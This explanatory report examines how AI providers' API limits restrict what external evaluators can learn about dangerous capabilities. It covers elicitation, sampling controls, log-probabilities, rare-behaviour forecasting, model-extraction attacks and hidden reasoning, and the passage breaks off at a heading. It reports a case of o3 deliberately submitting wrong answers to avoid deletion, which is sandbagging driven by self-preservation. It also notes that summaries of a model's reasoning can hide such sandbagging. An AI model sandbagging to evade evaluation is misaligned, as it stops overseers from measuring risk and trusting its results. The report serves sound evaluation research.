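# How provider API design limits what external evaluators can learn about dangerous AI capabilities

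## What external evaluators test, and what they reach through an API

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if used, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. External evaluators also run these tests. They include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR in the United States, and university researchers. They rarely have a copy of the model and instead reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the provider's model and receive its answers. The provider determines how much evaluators can find out, because it decides what a request may contain, how quickly requests may arrive, what they cost and which ones go unanswered.

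### A simple test

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the capture-the-flag challenge, a format the institute uses widely for cyber tests. The evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, on a target computer, and the model has to find it. For example, the target might run a small website with one security flaw, with the flag in a file that only the site's administrator can open. A model that returns the flag has presumably exploited the flaw. A program can compare the model's answer with the flag, so nobody has to judge the answer.

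A language model only reads and writes text. To let it act, the evaluator writes a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it tools and runs it over many steps. Here the scaffold sends the model its instructions and offers it one tool, a command line on an isolated machine. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This goes on until the model submits a flag or uses up its token budget, the total number of tokens that the evaluator allows it. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which models read and write and providers bill.)

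That is one attempt. The model's word choice is partly random, so attempts differ, and the evaluator might run ten. If the model finds the flag in three of them, its score is 30%.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Three captured flags show that the model can do this task, unless it cheated, for instance by finding a solution file left on the machine. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but failures do not set an upper bound.

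A score of zero out of ten may be bad luck. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail all ten about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power is roughly 0.60), while an attacker who can pay for a hundred attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Running more attempts reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a weakness that all the attempts share, such as a poor scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows (flaws in which a program writes more data than its memory has room for) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Another team, Project Naptime, put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

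The first result was nearly a false negative, a test result that misses a capability the model has. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, raised the result from 5% to 71%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines elicitation a little more broadly, as any effort to unlock or enhance a model's abilities after training, up to the level the test's purpose requires. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. Evaluators rewrite the instructions, add tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. If they have the access, they also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Such techniques can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more computing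 power in training, according to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a better-equipped person could draw out. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing what the best possible effort would produce. Evaluators therefore try to match the effort of a particular kind of adversary. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers aim for as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, but concede that how much effort is enough remains an open question. People can also find ways to draw more out of a model after testing ends. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper on elicitation techniques, points to numerous cases in which people drew out hidden capabilities, sometimes long after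 a model's release.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the test settings is really a claim about one testing configuration. They calculate how small handicaps compound. If each of nine features of a test setup keeps 95% of the model's performance, 63% remains; at 90% each, 39% remains. They acknowledge that treating the nine as independent is a simplification, because a strong scaffold can make up for a weak prompt.

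METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, and they do not reflect the model's ability. Examples include refusals on ethical grounds, a token limit that ends a run too early, and a rate limit that delays the model until whatever it was interacting with has expired. Real failures include faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. METR recommends that evaluators leave real failures in the score, but for a spurious failure either fix it and rerun the task, work around it and continue, or count the run as a success. (METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.) The scheme assumes that the evaluator can fix spurious failures, but an evaluator working through an API often cannot, because the provider controls the refusals and limits.

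### One request, from the scaffold to the model and back

Each turn of the loop in the cyber task is one API request. The scaffold sends the model's name, the conversation so far, the list of tools, a cap on the length of the reply and any other settings, along with the evaluator's secret key. Providers differ in the details of what happens next, so I use the documentation for Anthropic's Claude models, as it stood in late 2026, as an example.

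According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, an ordinary request can be at most 128 megabytes, and the network company Cloudflare rejects anything larger before it reaches Anthropic's servers. Text alone would rarely reach that limit, but a long series of screenshots might. The evaluator also needs a valid key with permission for what they are asking for, and the account's billing details must be in order.

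Anthropic also limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, with higher limits for accounts on higher tiers. A request that exceeds one of these rate limits returns an error with a waiting time. Each tier also has a monthly spending cap. An evaluator who reaches it gets an error with no waiting time, and every later request fails until access resumes.

The API also checks a request's settings, and newer models accept fewer of them. From Claude 4.6 on, an evaluator cannot prefill an answer, which means writing its first words for the model to continue. On several recent models, nobody can turn off the reasoning before the answer. The API rejects requests that try to do either.

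Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several current Claude models have safety classifiers, separate filters that can decline a request. The model itself may also decline. Anthropic labels both outcomes "refusal" and, when a classifier declined the request, adds a category that identifies the classifier.

If nothing blocks the request, the model generates text until it finishes, calls a tool, reaches the cap on reply length, or the conversation fills its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The scaffold receives the text, a count of the tokens used and a stop reason. In the cyber task, the stop reason is usually a tool call, so the scaffold runs the command and sends the next request.

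Evaluators using this path most need to know which limits produce errors. Wrong settings, oversized requests and exceeded rate limits all do, and Anthropic's client software retries temporary errors twice by default before reporting them. But a refusal, a reply that reached its length cap and a full context window all arrive as successful responses, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. A scaffold that doesn't check for these cases looks for a flag in the text, finds none and records a failed attempt, even though the reply may have been cut off partway through a command.

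Scaffolds can also cause such failures on their own. Anthropic warns that if a scaffold adds a line of text after a tool's output, Claude may end its turn with an empty reply. Logging the stop reason of every request takes little work and lets evaluators later separate attempts in which the model tried and failed from attempts that were cut short.

### Routes to the model and depths of access

Most outside evaluators use the public API, with the same type of account and limits as any customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to test a model this way, but they can't start until it is on sale.

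Some evaluators get API access to a model before its release, perhaps with some of the usual restrictions lifted. They work under a contract whose terms are rarely public, and they usually have little time. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, had a week at most.

A few evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. They can examine material the company would never send out, and they depend on its goodwill more than any other evaluators.

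How an evaluator reaches a model is a separate matter from how far into it the evaluator can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths, which they go on to build into formal access levels:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.
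- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, or some power to change them. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model thought each token was, or fine-tune the model on chosen data.
- White-box access opens everything, including the model's internal activations and the gradients that guide its training.

Charnock and colleagues count access to a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, as black-box access. They count permission to switch off the safety classifiers the same way, since in both cases the evaluator still sees only the model's input and output text. For the cyber task, though, either could matter more than any view of the internals, and the provider could grant both without revealing how the model works.

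### What the product allows and what the model can do

A test for dangerous capabilities can measure either what a customer could do with the product as sold or the most that the model could do in anyone's hands. Suppose that a safety classifier blocks all ten of an evaluator's attempts at a capture-the-flag hacking task. The evaluator has learned that a customer who sent the same requests to the product would have got nowhere, but has learned nothing about the model's skill at hacking.

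The second question matters because people other than customers may use a model. METR lists theft, open release and modification by the company's own employees, any of which could let someone retrain the model. Products also change. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again when a provider lengthens the context window or opens fine-tuning to customers, because either change may bring out abilities that users could not reach in the earlier product. For the same reason, it asks companies for helpful-only models and the ability to turn safeguards off.

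A limit can still mislead an evaluator who is testing only the product, unless it restricts attackers as much as it restricts the evaluator. It often restricts attackers less, because they may have a higher rate tier, more money, a wording that gets past the classifier, or six months to spend on a problem the evaluator gave a week. The evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of user the test should represent. The AI Security Institute tries to do this explicitly: if the worry is an inexperienced person, the prompts should be the kind that an inexperienced person writes.

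Once the evaluator has settled which question to ask, the remaining choices come in roughly this order:

1. How random the model's choice of words should be, and whether the API reveals the probabilities behind it.
2. How much reasoning to ask for, how much of it the evaluator can read, and whether the scaffold may write or edit any of the model's own words.
3. How much material each request and each reply can hold.
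4. How many tokens to allow for one attempt.
5. How many attempts the rate limits and the budget will pay for.
6. How to recognise refusals, and how to make sure that the intended model gave the answer.
7. Whether to ask the provider for more access, a request that researchers who study social media platforms have long experience of making.
8. How far the final score may understate the risk.

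## Sampling settings and token probabilities

Evaluators who can change the settings that control how random a model's wording is can look for the values at which the model performs best, which is part of elicitation. Many recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer let customers change these settings. Some of OpenAI's models also return the probability of each token, which lets evaluators measure how likely a rare output is without sampling until it appears, but its strongest models do not.

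### How a model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores, and a high one flattens them. Suppose that the model is about to type a command in the capture-the-flag task and has only three tokens to choose from, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

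| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

If token C begins the only command that would work, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes it about twelve times as likely. But the rest of the command must also be correct. If the command is 200 tokens long, and the higher temperature raises the risk of an error from 0.1% to 1% per token, the chance of completing it without errors falls from 82% to 13%. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so every attempt produces the same text, apart from differences caused by small irregularities in the computation.

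Top-p and top-k remove unlikely tokens from the draw. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explains that top-p sampling adds up token probabilities, starting with the most probable token, until they reach the chosen value, and excludes the remaining tokens. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9, tokens A and B together reach 91%, so C is excluded. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. AWS's *Request and Response*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud, recommends it for removing the "long tail" of improbable responses. Removing them makes sense for a customer service bot, but evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities may be looking for one of those responses.

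### Counting repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is called pass@K:

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

This measure suits capture-the-flag tasks, because a program can check every submitted flag and an attacker needs only one to be correct. It suits a biological task less well if checking each answer would take weeks in a laboratory.

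Evaluators have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts, and putting the observed rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The model in the earlier example found the flag in three of ten attempts. With p = 0.3, the formula gives a pass@5 of 83%. A better estimate is the share of all possible sets of five attempts that contain at least one success. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 231/252, or 92%.

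Averages over several tasks can mislead much more. Suppose two models each succeed on 1% of attempts across ten tasks. The first has a 1% chance on every task, while the second has a 10% chance on one task and no chance on the other nine. After 300 attempts per task, the first model will probably have solved nine or ten tasks and the second only one. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@K for each task and then average the results. Readers can't do this if a report gives only the average success rate.

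### What the providers allow now

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its older interfaces, lists temperature settings from 0 to 2 and top-p settings from 0 to 1. Evaluators can also request the log-probability of each token in the answer, along with those of up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. According to the page, support for these controls varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

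For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out custom temperature, custom top-p and log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the general rule for the family: customers must remove these settings unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so on those models an evaluator can have either the sampling controls or the reasoning. For a hard cyber task this is a poor trade, since a model that can't reason first is probably weaker at any temperature. (The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2, so an evaluator of that model would have to try the settings and see.)

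Anthropic has restricted its sampling settings in stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts either temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k produces an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same rule for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and warn that the settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out all three, as on Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the settings, but Anthropic dropped them from its Python library in August 2026. An evaluator who wants to vary the temperature of an older model therefore has to keep an old version of the library or construct the request another way.

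Google's approach is the hardest to notice. The software developer Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that all three settings have no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, though requests that contain them still work. His article covers only those two models, so Gemini 4 may handle the settings differently.

| Model | What happens to a non-default temperature |
|---|---|
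| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Works |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Error |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic says to leave it out |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored without an error |
| Open-weight models on the evaluator's own machines | Works at any value |

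Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no provider can remove its sampling settings. The temperature study discussed below ran such models at temperatures up to 4.2, more than double OpenAI's maximum.

### Settings that have no effect

An evaluator who receives an error at least learns that the setting is unavailable, but that information can get lost when requests go through an intermediary. OpenRouter passes requests to many providers through a single API, which makes it convenient for comparing models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that if a customer sends temperature, top-p or top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, the request succeeds but the settings have no effect. Anthropic's own API would have returned an error for the same non-default values.

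Suppose an evaluator uses OpenRouter to request 1,000 attempts at a task at each of four temperatures, but all 4,000 attempts run at the default temperature. The evaluator counts 21, 18, 24 and 19 successes. These differences are due to chance, but an evaluator who doesn't know the settings had no effect would naturally conclude that temperature hardly matters for this task. The success rate is still valid for the default setting. However, the evaluator will report a search over temperatures that never took place, and readers will give the elicitation more credit than it deserves.

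Evaluators may not be able to rely on the list of supported settings. According to EvoLink (2026), a company that also sells access to models, OpenRouter's machine-readable list still showed temperature and top-p as supported for the two Gemini models on 21 July 2026. EvoLink also found a Google page that gave default values for the settings but said that the model would ignore custom ones. OpenRouter's *Parameters* says that the company fills in a temperature of 1.0 when a customer leaves it out, so even a log of the request might show a value that the model never used.

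In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. One way of requesting alternative tokens returned a normal response without log-probabilities, and another returned an unexplained server error on some models. One user suspected that the API might accept a temperature setting and then ignore it. These are customers' tests, not statements from OpenAI, and the behaviour may have changed since, but they show why evaluators should check the content of a response as well as its status code.

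A test of 100 short requests will catch most of these problems. The evaluator asks the model for something with many possible answers, such as an invented surname, 50 times at a temperature of zero and 50 times at the default. Nearly all the answers at zero should be the same. If the two sets are equally varied, the temperature setting isn't reaching the model. The test is worth repeating for each combination of model and intermediary.

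### How much a better temperature is worth

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how much an evaluator loses by having to accept the default temperature. It measures how the chance of solving a question changes with temperature for four open models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B). The questions include programming problems, mathematics problems, and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. For each model and question, the paper typically uses 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. That is at least 24,000 answers, far more than most evaluators could pay for.

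Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model always solved it at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or it always failed at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then declined. At temperature zero the model gives one fixed answer, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%. An evaluator who runs everything at temperature zero for reproducibility will therefore never see the model solve a question of the second kind, however many attempts they make.

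Orly and colleagues then asked whether it helps to spread attempts over several temperatures. If attempt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K). They developed a way to find a nearly ideal mix of temperatures for a whole set of questions. This mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit K. Spreading attempts evenly over the range did only slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature, because some attempts always used a good temperature.

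An evaluator who can set the temperature needs only to tune one value for the number of attempts they plan to make, or to spread the attempts across several temperatures if tuning is impractical. These results don't directly show how well an evaluator would do without that control, because that depends on how far the provider's default is from the best value for the task.

A useful concept from the study is what Orly and colleagues call the efficient range, the temperatures at which the model has at least half its best success rate. Say that a model succeeds on 0.2% of attempts at its best temperature and 0.1% at the default, which puts the default right at the edge of the range. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the evaluator needs

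K = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. This comes to about 1,500 at the best temperature and about 3,000 at the default. For small p, halving the success rate doubles the number of attempts, so as long as the default is inside the efficient range, twice as many attempts will make up for the lost control. Whether the evaluator can afford them depends on prices and rate limits.

Three things could make the loss greater. The range of efficient temperatures shrinks as questions get harder, although Orly and colleagues found that it shrinks slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the difficulty. Hard questions are also less likely to share an efficient temperature. Finally, tests of dangerous capabilities often contain tasks that models can only just do, and the default temperature is more likely to be a bad fit for these than for easy tasks.

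A fixed top-p or top-k can also make some outputs impossible to sample. If the provider fixes top-p at 0.95, the default that EvoLink reports for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a token outside the top 95% of probability at that point in the text will never appear, however many attempts an evaluator makes. The model might still reach the same exploit through different wording. But someone who stole the model could remove the cut-off, so extra attempts through the API don't fully substitute for control over the cut-off.

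The last difficulty is that the study used small models and short tasks. A frontier model working on a cyber task for several hours samples many tokens and gets new information from its tools, which adds variety even at a low temperature. It can also notice a failed command and try another. I would guess that temperature matters less here than in a one-shot programming problem, but no one has published a comparable study of a frontier agent, and outsiders can't run one on models that don't let them set the temperature. At best, they can test an older model from the same provider that still does, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measure how far its default temperature is from its best one.

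Evaluators can also create variety themselves by rewording the task or suggesting a different line of attack in each attempt, such as the login form in the first, the file upload in the second, and the outdated software in the third. This makes attempts differ more meaningfully than random word choice does, but it takes more work, and the evaluator has to avoid giving away the solution.

### What log-probabilities add

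Sampling is an inefficient way to measure small probabilities. If an evaluator makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 300 attempts about 5% of the time. In general, after n attempts with no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts.

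If a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of responses, an evaluator with 300 attempts has only a 3% chance of seeing it, while a provider that answers a million similar requests should expect it about a hundred times.

Log-probabilities can replace repeated sampling when the evaluator knows what output to look for. The probability of a piece of text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the text. If a forbidden instruction is ten tokens long and each token has a 50% chance given the ones before, the model will write the whole instruction about 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who can only sample would need about 3,000 attempts for a good chance of seeing it once, and many more to estimate the rate. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the rate from one pass of the model over the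 text.

Evaluators can use only the token probabilities that the API returns. OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model has written and for up to 20 alternatives at each position. If the first token of a forbidden instruction is among those alternatives, the evaluator learns its probability. To get the probability of the second token, the evaluator has to make the model continue from the first, which generally means prefilling the answer. A token ranked 21st or lower doesn't appear among the alternatives.

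Log-probabilities also have limits that no API could remove. A model can express the same dangerous instruction in thousands of ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the total probability that the model gives the instruction. In a reasoning model, the answer also depends on the reasoning before it, which differs each time, so the evaluator would have to sample many pieces of reasoning and average the answer's probability over them. Log-probabilities are of little direct use for the capture-the-flag task, where success takes a long series of commands and replies. They are better suited to questions about what a model will say, such as whether it will reveal a step in making a chemical weapon.

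### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses log-probabilities to try to estimate risks that are too rare to appear in testing. For example, a company might test a model with a thousand requests and see nothing bad happen, then need to know how dangerous the worst case will be when customers send a hundred thousand requests of the same kind.

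Their method rests on the fact that a request which fails to produce a harmful answer still has some probability of producing one. They call this its elicitation probability, p. Most requests have a tiny p, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. The researchers measure p for every request in the test, pick the ten highest values, and convert each into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

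Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that at the top end this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

This means −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the highest p is about 0.1% in a hundred requests and 1% in a thousand. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10⁻¹·³³, or about 4.6%, for ten thousand requests, and about 13% for a hundred thousand. An evaluator who saw no harmful answer in the test would still have reason to expect that at least one of the hundred thousand requests produces a harmful answer about one time in eight.

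Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these and compared them with the worst request in groups of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

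The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually works well but sometimes fails badly, and an evaluator making a single forecast can't tell which has happened.

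The method underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues assume that customers will send the same kinds of requests as the testers, and that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the forecast. The result also depends on only ten requests, so a different test set might have given a different line.

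An outside evaluator without log-probabilities could instead sample each request repeatedly. Jones and colleagues say that this comes closer to what they want to measure but takes much more compute. With 1,000 requests and 1,000 samples of each, the evaluator would need a million answers, whereas log-probabilities would take about a thousand passes through the model. Even with that many samples, a request whose true p is well below 0.1% will probably produce no harmful answers. Its estimated p is then zero, so it has no usable score and can't be used to fit the line. Sampling therefore works only if at least ten requests produce the behaviour occasionally.

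In later work on repeated sampling, Orly and colleagues found that the success rate on a single question can change a great deal with temperature, and that the best temperature varies from question to question. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to the temperature at which it was measured. A forecast made at the default temperature may hold for customers who can't change it, but will tend to be too low for someone who has the model's weights and can choose a temperature for each request.

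### Why providers restrict these controls

The release note announcing the removal of the settings from Claude Sonnet 5 gives no reason, and neither does OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra. The best-known reason for restricting log-probabilities is to prevent model theft. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that customers could use log-probabilities to recover part of a model through its API.

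The attack works because a language model condenses what it has computed about the next token into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The final layer turns this list into scores for the whole vocabulary, which may be 100,000 tokens, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for enough different prompts can count these ways, which gives the length of the hidden list, and can then reconstruct the final layer up to an unknown change of coordinates.

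"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted models' final layers through an API that showed log-probabilities only for the top few tokens. The attackers used logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's score, to raise a few tokens at a time into the top group until they had scores for the whole vocabulary. Extracting the final layer cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. The attackers also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

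This attack is a reason for caution, but it doesn't justify as much restriction as providers have imposed. The final layer is a small part of a model and can't do anything without the rest. The most efficient form of the attack needs both log-probabilities and logit bias, so a provider can block it by restricting their combined use, although slower versions use logit bias alone. An evaluator who wants the probability of one specified answer doesn't need logit bias if the API will score text they supply. A provider could return that single number, rounded, to a few organisations that have signed a contract. This would be much less risky than offering log-probabilities to every customer.

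Preventing theft is an even weaker reason to fix the temperature, because this setting reveals nothing comparable about the model's final layer. Providers may fix it for ordinary product reasons. Customers who choose a bad value get bad answers and blame the model, and a high temperature can introduce errors at many points in a long stretch of reasoning. That would fit with OpenAI's decision to allow the setting only when reasoning is off.

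Watermarking may be another reason Anthropic removed these settings. Some of its models leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack this watermark if the customer has changed temperature, top-p or top-k. Keeping these settings fixed would prevent that, although Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason.

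Neither reason applies to an evaluator who knows what the settings do and has no plans to publish the model's text. Restoring control of temperature, top-p and top-k for a few accounts would not reveal any weights, and it would let evaluators check how much they miss at the default settings. Until then, an evaluator should report the result as a measurement at the default settings and compensate by making more attempts, at least twice as many if the budget allows.

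## Hidden reasoning, prefilled answers and edited conversations

Extra attempts show an evaluator more precisely how often a model fails, but not why. Suppose a model never finds the flag in the capture-the-flag task. That would be reassuring only if the model lacked the skill. It may instead have declined to help with hacking, or recognised the test and failed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

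Evaluators have tried to tell these explanations apart by reading the model's reasoning, prefilling its answers, and restarting runs from an earlier point with something changed. Anthropic now restricts all three on its newest models, and OpenAI also withholds the reasoning from ordinary customers.

### What each method can show

The reasoning text can show why a run failed. The model probably lacked knowledge if the text ends with "I don't recognise this service", and it refused if the text ends with "I shouldn't help break into this machine". The commands could look the same in both cases, with a few weak attempts before the model gives up.

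O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a case from 2025. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 model on chemistry questions, along with a hidden note which warned that a high score would lead to a model's deletion. The model still worked out every correct answer, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. An evaluator who saw only the submitted answers would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

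Prefilling lets evaluators see how a model continues from an opening it didn't write. If the model declines a question, the evaluator can supply the start of a cooperative answer and judge the rest. A competent continuation shows that the model had the knowledge and failed earlier because it refused. A poor continuation is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model had no chance to plan the answer. Evaluators can also supply half of a solution to a harmless problem to learn which half is difficult for the model.

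Forced tool use, a related control, makes the model call a tool when it might otherwise reply in text. This is useful if an agent keeps describing actions instead of taking them.

An evaluator can test a suspected cause of failure by replaying the run. Suppose they think the model failed a capture-the-flag task because it misread a file. They can correct the misreading and run the rest of the task ten times, then run it ten more times from the same point without the correction. If the model finds the flag in seven of the corrected runs and one of the others, the misreading contributed to the failure. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the model described its own thinking accurately.

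### What the providers allow

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, could show its reasoning step by step. Anthropic began returning a summary of the reasoning by default with the Claude 4 models that May. Since the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company's policy has been never to give customers the raw reasoning.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers of most recent models get no reasoning text unless they ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic believes these summaries preserve the key ideas. But an evaluator looking for sandbagging may need one passing remark from a long stretch of reasoning, and a summariser could reasonably leave it out. The response does include a count of the reasoning tokens, so the evaluator can at least see whether the model stopped reasoning after 50 tokens or 50,000.

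On several models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic may refuse a request for the model to put its reasoning in the answer, and label the request "reasoning_extraction". An evaluator who reuses an old test prompt with this instruction could therefore cause failures unrelated to the task.

The API also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The evaluator can't read it, but the scaffold sends it back with the next request so that the model can build on its earlier thinking. As Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains in the developer documentation, on the newest models this copy works only under certain conditions:

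- The text before it must be unchanged, including the instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. Otherwise the request can fail with an error.
- The model receiving it must be able to read it. Fable 5.2 can read the reasoning of many other Claude models, but only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read Fable 5.2's.
- For Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it must come from the account that produced it or a linked one.

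If an evaluator sends earlier reasoning back to the wrong model or from the wrong account, the API drops the reasoning and the request still succeeds. This could mislead a second team that tries to check a result. If a university group continues a run from another organisation's saved transcript, the model will work without its earlier reasoning, and the group will see no error. Anthropic offers an optional setting that lists dropped reasoning in the response, and evaluators who reuse transcripts should turn it on.

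Anthropic introduced these restrictions model by model:

| Claude model | Prefill | Forced tool use | Editing text that comes before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Error | Error | Error for every account |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Error | Error | Error for accounts created since 31 August 2026 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Error | Works | Error for accounts created since 31 August 2026 |
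| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Error | Works | No check |
| Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Works with reasoning off | Works with reasoning off | No check |

Prefill is therefore still available only on models from 2025, and only when they can't reason before answering. Evaluators who used it to get a fixed format can instead use Anthropic's structured outputs, which make the model follow a given layout. The best substitute for distinguishing refusal from inability is a helpful-only model, which customers can't buy.

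OpenAI also encrypts its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 tells customers who manage the conversation history themselves to send back everything the model produced, including the encrypted reasoning if OpenAI isn't storing the conversation. GPT-5.6 uses its reasoning from all earlier turns by default, but customers can limit it to the current turn. The guidance doesn't mention a check on edited history like Anthropic's, but evaluators should try an edit on the current GPT-6 models before assuming there isn't one. Google's Gemini 3 models, from late 2025, returned summaries of their reasoning and an encrypted signature that developers had to send back with tool calls. Gemini 4 may have different rules.

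### Correcting step 12 of a failed run

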